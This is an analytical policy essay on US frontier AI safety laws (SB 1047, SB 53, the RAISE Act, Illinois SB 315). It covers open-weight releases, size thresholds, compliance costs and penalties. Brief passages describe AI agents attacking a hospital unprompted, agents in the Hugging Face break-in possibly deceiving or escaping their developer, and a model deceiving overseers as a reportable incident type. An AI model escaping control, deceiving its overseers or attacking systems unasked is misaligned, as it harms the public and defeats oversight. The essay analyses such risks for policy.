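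Rules for American developers can still be useful. For models weaker than the best Chinese one, the opponents are mostly right, since blocking an American release removes little danger and gives Chinese developers more customers. But the most capable American models are ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on Raschka's index, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, criminals and rival laboratories would have that ability at once instead of waiting some months for an open equivalent. That delay gives defenders time to prepare. A domestic rule can preserve it, but can do little more without foreign cooperation.

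Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought the delay before open models match closed ones had nearly vanished. Mythos is a closed model that Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. AISI's results suggest that Uren's conclusion was premature. The best open model AISI tested matched closed models from the previous November and February, which predated Mythos's large jump in ability.

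Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because China would be a potential victim too. Z.ai helped write a framework with stricter precautions for open weights, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes the problem seriously. But its practice still lags far behind the framework, since its model GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests.

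### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

A government could reward developers for publishing open models rather than restrict such models, as Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). They believe that developers choose Chinese models largely because American releases are voluntary and irregular, which makes them impossible to plan around. They also cite testing that found Chinese models much easier to manipulate than American ones, and point to several Chinese models that write less secure code depending on who the user is.

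The leading American laboratories want Congress to let them cooperate against threats such as distillation and the theft of their models. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, so companies that jointly refused to serve a customer they suspected of such activity could face a lawsuit. Under one proposal, a laboratory could claim antitrust protection for this cooperation if it committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

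The trade is attractive because it compensates developers for some of the public benefit they would otherwise give away. In the earlier example, a developer kept its model closed because it would have gained $20 million from an open release but expected to pay $30 million for harm. Antitrust protection worth another $15 million would change its decision. The evaluation would also let the government stop a dangerous release without restricting open models in general.

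Laboratories might refuse to publish the weights of older models in exchange for permission to cooperate with their rivals against theft. A company that still earned $800 million a year from an older model, and expected to lose half of that once other firms could host it at cost, would be giving up $400 million a year. If several companies refused, the public would lose useful cooperation against theft because of a disagreement about publishing weights. Meta and Amazon, which already publish weights, could get the protection for doing roughly what they do now.

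The effect also depends on how "capable" is defined. A laboratory could meet a loose definition with models well behind the Chinese ones, and few developers would switch to them. A strict definition would give Chinese laboratories better American weights to build on, reducing their need for the distillation that the cooperation is meant to stop. Antitrust protection also carries a risk, because companies that may lawfully discuss suspicious customers might find it easier to discuss prices or the pace of releases.

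The hardest case is a model that fails its evaluation. If the laboratory keeps its antitrust protection, it has a reason to submit models that will fail, since it can then keep selling them as closed products. If the laboratory loses the protection, it and anyone who wants more American open models have a reason to press the evaluator to pass the model.

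## Whether rules based on size cover the right developers

Lawmakers have mostly used size to decide which developers a safety law covers, measuring it by the computing power used to train a model, the cost of that training and the developer's revenue. Startups and investors object that such rules will burden small firms. Governor Newsom objected that these rules miss small models that could be just as dangerous. Moving a threshold to address one objection usually strengthens the other.

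### Newsom's veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because "smaller, specialized models" might be equally or more dangerous. Second, it would have applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

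Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. He wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology and was informed by "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI systems and their abilities are developing. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was writing and to risk analyses by state agencies. He also announced a study of leading models by several academics, including Fei-Fei Li, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

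In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi replied that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This understates the bill, which also required developers to take reasonable care and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Newsom's point about use is weak for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a pathogen can ask a chatbot at home, where rules for hospitals and power stations would not apply. Such rules also would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. The point is stronger for accidents, since an agent that controls a power station can do more damage than the same model summarising emails.

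His point about specialised models is stronger. Evo 2, a DNA model published in 2025, took about 2×10²⁴ operations to train, or 2 percent of SB 1047's threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already addressed this problem. It introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and set another, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump later revoked the order, and SB 1047 had no separate threshold for biological models.

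SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, doesn't either. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised biology model falls outside the law however much computing power was used to train it. Newsom could answer that SB 53's much lighter duties reduce the harm a badly placed boundary does to innovation, but they don't address his concern that SB 1047 would miss dangerous models.

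### From training cost to revenue

Of the three measures of size, computing power roughly indicates what a model can do, revenue indicates whether its developer can afford lawyers and safety testers, and training cost gives some indication of both.

When Wiener introduced SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second part would have covered capable models that were cheap to train, and more startups as training became more efficient. In June 2024 lawmakers removed the second part and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Wiener defended the bill by saying its cost tests would exempt most smaller startups, West Hawaii Today reported.

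New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also counted smaller models as frontier models if a developer had spent more than $5 million on computing power to make them by distillation. The distillation rule looks like an answer to Newsom's first point, but it would have had little effect on small companies, because a developer that had spent only $6 million, all of it on distilling a powerful model, would still have been far below the $100 million total.

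SB 53 bases its heavier duties on a developer's revenue. Lawmakers raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also excluded models below the computing threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer. New York then replaced its spending test with the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also adopted this threshold.

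The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, classified developers by both revenue and AI spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds were $5 billion and $10 billion. Trahan has since revised the bill.

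### Three developers under each law

Suppose a large closed laboratory with $6 billion in annual revenue has spent $12 billion on AI in three years and trains a model with 10²⁷ operations. A startup with $5 million in revenue spends $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model that another company trained with 2×10²⁶ operations. A third company, with $20 million in revenue, has found a cheap way to train. It spends $60 million on 1.5×10²⁶ operations and produces a model nearly as capable as the large laboratory's.

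| Law | Large closed laboratory | Startup fine-tuning an open model | Low-revenue developer with a cheap, capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, original version | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | All duties | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | All duties | Probably not covered | Basic duties |
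| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | All duties | Probably not covered | Basic duties |

SB 53 doesn't cover the startup because a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the startup used far fewer. Its fine-tuned model still counts as a frontier model, since the total includes the computing power used in the original training. New York's law also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

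The Illinois entry is less certain because an earlier text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, doesn't state as clearly that the developer must have used all of the computing power itself. A court would probably read the text as requiring this, because otherwise a student who fine-tuned a large open model on a laptop would have to report to the state. The FRONTIER Act's summary is unclear on the same point.

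The third company is the one Newsom worried about. Unlike SB 1047, the laws passed since 2025 cover it. But if it needed only 6×10²⁵ operations, none of the laws in the table would. SB 53 also encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, but this company would not be a frontier developer. Under its original threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's AI Act would have presumed that the company's model posed systemic risk.

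A company can also have little revenue but a lot of money. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was reportedly worth $32 billion before it sold anything. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the federal draft of June 2026 had a revenue threshold even for basic duties. Such a laboratory could therefore have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, called this the "Ilya loophole" and praised the FRONTIER Act for closing it.

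The bill closed only part of this gap. Its basic duties had no revenue requirement, but the heavier ones applied only to developers that met the spending threshold and also had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory with no sales could spend $20 billion without needing a safety framework or an audit. SB 53 has a similar gap because it counts revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that launched its first product in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December would not have the heavier duties until January 2028.

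### What compliance costs

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, objects to state bills partly because of paperwork. In the firm's article *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) complain that many of these bills require "complex, costly administrative processes" and impose costs far outside the state.

Good figures on compliance costs are scarce. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with the RAISE Act. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. These estimates are very rough and exclude the cost of delaying a release. At $150 an hour, the work would cost about $160,000 to $420,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 3 to 8 percent for one earning $5 million.

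European figures also suggest that much of the expense does not depend on a company's size. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality-management system the AI Act requires for high-risk uses such as hiring, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These rules apply to small companies as well as large ones.

So the startups are right about how such costs work, but American frontier laws mostly exempt them. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from the campaign for that bill, said the vast majority of AI startups would have "little or no new duties", and the bill's thresholds support this. A startup could still pay indirectly if a developer raised the price of the model the startup uses. Suppose compliance costs the developer $20 million a year, and it passes all of this on to customers who pay it $5 billion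 a year. Prices would rise by 0.4 percent, and a startup spending $200,000 a year on the model would pay another $800.

A growing company might also hold itself back to stay below a threshold. In France, where many employment rules begin at 50 employees, economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49. An AI company with $495 million in revenue is unlikely to do this under SB 53. If it turned down a $20 million contract with a 20 percent profit margin, it would give up $4 million in profit to avoid paperwork that probably costs less. Staying just below the threshold might have been worthwhile under SB 1047, which included annual audits and larger penalties.

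### Whether safety law protects large companies

A related claim is that big AI companies welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. Regulation can have that effect even if companies don't conspire to bring it about. A study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors, and the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers and keep Google.

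The lobbying over SB 1047 doesn't fit the claim well. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, though it would not have covered most of their potential competitors. By 2026 OpenAI had changed its position and proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A company that already meets a rule gives up little by supporting it. But OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to prefer one national rule to several state ones, and it stood to benefit if stricter state laws were overridden. It is unclear from the proposal which of these reasons mattered most.

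Anthropic's record is also mixed. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt startups that fall below a threshold for revenue or research spending, so it seems unlikely to keep them out. If anything, a law that applies only above $500 million in revenue gives a small advantage to the companies below it.

The claim is more plausible for companies just above the thresholds. A developer with $600 million in revenue has the same duties under SB 53 as Google, which earns hundreds of times as much and has far more lawyers. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduced this problem by reserving the most expensive duties for a small group, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* counts as roughly five companies. Rules that made it risky to publish weights could also help closed developers, because small firms would lose the open models they build on, even if those firms were themselves exempt.

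### How long a fixed threshold stays useful

As technology improves, a computing threshold becomes worse at identifying which developers to regulate. More companies can afford to cross it, including some whose models are no longer exceptional. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, so models below the threshold become more capable.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developers will be smaller, since each trains several models. If each had five, 200 models would mean 40 developers. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act told Ripon Advance that the bill focused on a "handful of companies", but its basic duties may soon cover more than that.

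DeepSeek's V3 model was an early example of the second change. The Chinese company trained it in 2024 with about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, 3 percent of the American threshold, and put the cost of the computing at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a further-trained version that came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that computing thresholds might not be sustainable because new designs keep making training more efficient.

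Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This gives a rough way to calculate how long a threshold will work. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, the threshold is T, and the requirement halves every h months, then the number of months before a developer can produce that ability below the threshold is:

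h × log₂(C ÷ T)

For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the results are as follows.

| Computing power when the ability first appears | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10²⁶ operations | 8 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 10²⁷ operations | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 10²⁸ operations | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations should cover most models that are the first to have a new dangerous ability, because the developers who get there first usually train very large models. It is much less likely to cover later models with the same ability. An ability that first needed 10²⁷ operations might be available below the threshold a little over two years later. This estimate is based on how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities could spread faster or slower. Distillation in particular may shorten the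 delay.

Falling usage costs make the problem worse, because the thresholds count only the computing power used in training. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a task many times. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In simulated cyberattack tests that AISI published in 2026, an attacker could have run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one run with Claude Opus. Repeated attempts won't make up for every missing skill, but they help with tasks such as hacking, where the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt worked.

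SB 1047's cost test would have exempted larger models as computing got cheaper. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, the $100 million threshold could change only with inflation. At Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million bought 1.4×10²⁶. If computing became half as expensive, it would buy 2.9×10²⁶, and a model would need twice as many operations to be covered. This would have kept ordinary companies out, but it would also have exempted more of the models that worried Newsom.

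### Updating the thresholds

Lawmakers knew that their thresholds would go out of date. The text of SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, says that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law requires the California Department of Technology to review its definitions and recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the department can't change the thresholds itself.

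This is slow compared with the technology. The department considered only comments received before 1 June 2026. If the California Legislature passed a new definition in 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every eight months, it would fall about fivefold in that time.

Letting an agency change the thresholds would be faster, but startups would be less certain whether they would be covered next year. The FRONTIER Act took a middle course in July by letting an official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects small firms and lets regulators drop models that have become ordinary, but it doesn't let them extend coverage to a dangerous model that was cheap to train. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* proposed the reverse, a power to lower the computing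 threshold.

Congress could define frontier models by what they can do instead of by numerical thresholds. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act takes this approach, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. It is closest to Newsom's request for a law based on actual risk, and it could cover all three developers above if their models were dangerous enough. But a developer can't be sure what a model can do until after training and testing it. If 1,000 small companies each had to spend $50,000 on tests to find out whether the law applied to them, they would spend $50 million in total, and nearly all would learn that they were exempt.

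A threshold based on computing power avoids this expense. Outsiders can estimate computing power from the number of chips and how long they ran, but it is an imperfect sign of capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier. LawAI, a research institute, still considers computing power an "excellent initial filter" and recommends combining it with capability tests, exemptions and several tiers of duties.

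Tiers could also narrow the gap that exemptions leave. A legislature could require a short standard test for biological and hacking skills from anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and reserve safety frameworks and audits for rich companies and for models that do badly on the test. If the test cost $50,000, it would add less than 0.1 percent to the costs of the company that spent $60 million on training, and the student with a laptop would pay nothing. DeepSeek V3 would have been below even this threshold. To catch the cheapest dangerous models, lawmakers would have to set a lower threshold, or a separate one for specialised models as Biden's order did.

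## How the state laws passed since 2025 answered the objections

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to look for a better-informed alternative. The academics he had asked for help reported in June 2025 and recommended starting with transparency. A state would require developers to disclose what they know about their models' risks, and could later use that evidence to decide which stricter rules it needs. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that largely follow this approach.

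### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, led the study with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the open letter against the bill, was a senior adviser. The draft's reviewers included Ion Stoica, who had also signed the letter, and Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, so the result was hard for either side to dismiss.

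*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. Its case for transparency begins with the gap between what developers and governments know. Developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong in testing, but the industry had no common practice on how much of this to disclose, so lawmakers who wrote detailed safety rules would be working from poor information. The report also drew lessons from consumer products and energy, where companies sometimes knew about dangers long before the public did. Tobacco companies, for example, had their own evidence that smoking caused cancer years before they admitted it.

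Under the report's "trust but verify" approach, developers would publish how they manage risks, and others would check their claims. Whistleblowers would need legal protection, as would outside evaluators, whom developers might otherwise sue for probing their models for flaws. A reporting system would collect information about harm models cause after release.

Bommasani and colleagues did not want lawmakers to wait for a disaster before acting. They counted simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests as evidence, along with past harm. The evidence was also changing quickly. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the final report found more evidence of weapons risks and loss of control than the draft had three months earlier.

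Disclosure duties largely avoid the objection about uncertainty, but disclosure prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If a developer reports that its model did badly on a biological weapons safety test, customers may leave or lawmakers may respond, but if neither happens, the model stays on sale.

### SB 53 in California

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a small bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The idea for the cluster came from SB 1047 (bill text on LegiPlex) and was meant to help researchers who could not afford enough computing power. In July he added the disclosure duties, which he said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* drew on the California Report. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53 with two other state bills and found that all three had dropped SB 1047's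 liability provisions, partly because of the controversy over them.

The most important change was to the central duty. SB 53 replaced reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases with a duty to follow the developer's own published framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. In AGORA's copy of the law, the California Legislature says that safety will partly depend on "due care", but the phrase appears only in the opening findings, which don't create a duty.

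A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This flexibility is useful when better tests appear, but it also lets a company withdraw a promise that has become inconvenient.

SB 53 contains no shutdown requirement and creates no claim for damages, though it leaves victims' rights under other laws unchanged. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which SB 1047's critics had rarely discussed. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. The Hugging Face break-in later showed why covering internal models matters, since the models involved were still in testing.

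Industry lobbying helped make California's AI safety law milder, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Lawmakers removed the requirement for independent audits, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes, and cut the maximum penalty. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report serious incidents but faces no fine under the act for failing to.

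In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had accepted comparable federal or European ones. The final law, SB 53, partly grants this request. It lets the Office of Emergency Services approve a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then follow that standard instead, but breaking it would also violate SB 53. New York and Illinois included similar provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). These provisions reduce duplicate paperwork without letting a company choose a weaker rule.

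### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 kept SB 1047's protection for employees who report dangers, but lawmakers narrowed the protected group during drafting. In July 2025 the bill covered contractors as well as employees, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The final text protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced this narrowing to late amendments.

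The protection is substantial for the employees it covers. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that reporting a danger contributed to, say, her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response.

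SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover an engineer who works on a chatbot's payment system, even if she discovers that her company has hidden a failed safety test. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation of SB 53 to the authorities. But because SB 53 makes few actions illegal, the general law would help her less if the company had followed a weak framework exactly. The company might then have broken no law, even though the danger was real.

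### How New York's RAISE Act changed before it took effect

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by large margins. The bill had no shutdown requirement but otherwise kept more of SB 1047 than SB 53 did. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to put appropriate safeguards in place. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. An earlier version had also required annual independent audits.

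Governor Kathy Hochul was responsible for most of the changes that followed. In December she reportedly proposed replacing nearly the whole text with SB 53's. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, and Hochul did so after negotiating with the sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature made the changes in early 2026.

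New York's final law does not ban unreasonably risky releases. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. The state kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much stricter than California's, and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general labour law already protects employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a serious danger to public safety.

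Technology companies and their trade groups had urged Hochul to veto or rewrite the bill. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had raised more than $100 million, and in November 2025 it chose Bores's campaign for Congress as its first target. The fund cannot have affected the June vote on RAISE, because it did not exist yet. It might have influenced the rewriting, but no public evidence shows that it did. Hochul also had other reasons to copy California, since companies wanted the two states' rules to match and President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

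### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, with the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York. Its main addition is the annual independent audit that California and New York had both dropped. According to a July 2026 Morrison Foerster briefing, audits of large frontier developers begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

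Under a transparency law alone, the public can read a developer's safety framework but can't tell whether the developer follows it. Audits address this weakness. If a framework promises that two teams will test every new model before release, an auditor with access to internal records can check whether both teams did. The audits cover only compliance, so they don't strengthen a weak framework. They start in 2028, which gives auditors two more years to develop their methods than SB 1047 would have.

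None of the three states adopted SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The table shows how California and New York handled the features opponents had criticised and the whistleblower protection many AI workers had wanted.

| Feature of SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care and ban on unreasonably risky releases | Replaced by a duty to follow the developer's own framework | Replaced in the same way |
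| State lawsuits for damages | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Dropped |
| Annual independent audits | Dropped | Dropped |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept for certain employees | Left to existing labour law |

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $300 million on computing power to train a model. In its framework, the developer promises not to release any model that can carry out cyberattacks until outside testers have approved the safeguards. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases the model in March without the outside test. In April a customer's agent running on the model attacks a hospital network without anyone telling it to. Sixty patients die, and the attack causes $1.2 billion in property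 damage. The developer learns on 1 May that its model was responsible.

This would be a reportable incident under all three laws. If each had been in force, the consequences would have been as follows.

| Law | Deadline for the report | Who can sue under the law | Largest penalty for ignoring the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 4 May | Attorney general | $30 million, plus damages |
| SB 53 | 16 May | Attorney general | $1 million |
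| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 4 May | Attorney general | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, final version | 4 May | Attorney general | $1 million |

Under SB 1047, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the $300 million spent on computing, and damages had no fixed limit. Under SB 53, the developer reports to the Office of Emergency Services. If the agent were still attacking hospitals on 1 May, the developer would also have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that missed the deadline and ignored its framework could owe $2 million in California, or $4 million in New York if the court treated the late report as a subsequent violation.

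These penalties would barely affect a company of this size. If launching early had brought in an extra $150 million in profit, a $1 million penalty would take less than 1 percent of it. The largest financial threat would be negligence lawsuits from the patients' families, which all three laws allow. SB 53 might help the families, because California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm. No court has yet decided whether SB 53 is such a law, but the written promise would be useful evidence either way.

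SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in that it allows penalties before any harm occurs. SB 1047's final text would have let the attorney general seek the $30 million only because the violation caused harm. The company broke SB 53 in March, when it ignored its framework, so the attorney general could have sued before anyone died. Anthropic objected in 2024 to penalties before any harm, but it supported SB 53. The two positions are compatible, because a court can check whether outside testers approved the safeguards much more easily than it can decide whether a company took reasonable care.

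The example also shows the law's largest gap. The company could have removed the promise about outside testers the day before the launch, then published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It would have had to follow only the weaker version, so the release itself would probably not have violated SB 53. The families could still have argued that the company was careless, and the public would have learned about the change.

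### What is known about SB 53's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, so nearly all the experience so far comes from California. In December 2025, Anthropic published a safety framework written for SB 53, and other large developers already had safety frameworks of some kind.

An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a safety framework that a company wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required extra safeguards against deceptive behavior by the model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a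 model could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

This is a smaller version of the old objection about uncertain duties, except that the developer wrote the unclear sentence and can clarify it. After such an accusation, a company may clarify its promises by narrowing them.

The public can't yet see how many incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts individual reports from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports by the same date. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, but it delays the evidence the law was supposed to produce.

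California's most prominent AI safety case of 2026, its lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, relied on older law. The break-in also shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is, since the law lists only four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No |
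| Harm from a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The answer to the last question depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely escaped unnoticed, and on the purpose of the test, because SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so a court might find that the exclusion doesn't apply. The answer would have been much clearer under SB 1047. That bill would have required reports of near misses, including autonomous behaviour nobody had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

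*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It finds that models have now exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases, risks that were hypothetical when the law passed. It recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state strengthen outside evaluation. It also warns that early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, will shape the law's effect for years. Some of its contributors now work for organisations with a stake in those decisions, including Cuéllar at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services.

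The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports the basic approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* treats the three state laws as evidence of a "meaningful consensus". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, however, finds that states and countries still disagree on definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

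The harms that opponents predicted from SB 1047 have not appeared under SB 53. But SB 53 omitted the provisions they expected to cause those harms, so its first year is weak evidence of what the stronger bill would have done, including whether it would have prevented the incidents of 2026.

### Whether the concessions left the laws too weak

Supporters of stronger rules think the states gave up too much. ARI argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" now that several companies have reported higher biological risks from their models and found people using them in cyberattacks. Disclosing a known danger doesn't remove it. A developer could publish an honest assessment that its model gives substantial help with a pathogen, say that it considers the risk acceptable, and release the model without violating SB 53.

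Defenders can reply that few companies would want to publish such an assessment, because it would be read by customers, insurers, courts and lawmakers considering a stricter law. This pressure is real, but it is stronger on some companies than others. A company that sells to banks has a reputation to protect, while one running out of money may care more about launching on time.

State laws require developers to report incidents, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that they don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A company that automatically deletes its agents' activity logs after ten days could discover an incident, let the logs be deleted and still file a report on day 15. SB 53 requires a "short and plain statement", which the company could write without the logs. After an aircraft accident, by contrast,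 investigators can examine the flight recorder instead of relying on the airline's summary.

States may also fail to learn from one another's reports. A developer might tell New York about a dangerous flaw within three days but not tell California for another 12. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Access to that platform would be one practical benefit of putting New York's oversight office in its financial regulator.

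Both weaknesses would be fairly easy to fix. Lawmakers could require developers to preserve logs after an incident, or to report near misses, without anyone having to agree on what makes a model safe. A binding safety standard is harder to justify, because regulators would have to rely on the same immature tests that made SB 1047's duties uncertain. But the critics are right that the states' main concession went further than this problem required. Lawmakers could have kept audits and larger penalties for broken promises without restoring a general duty of care.

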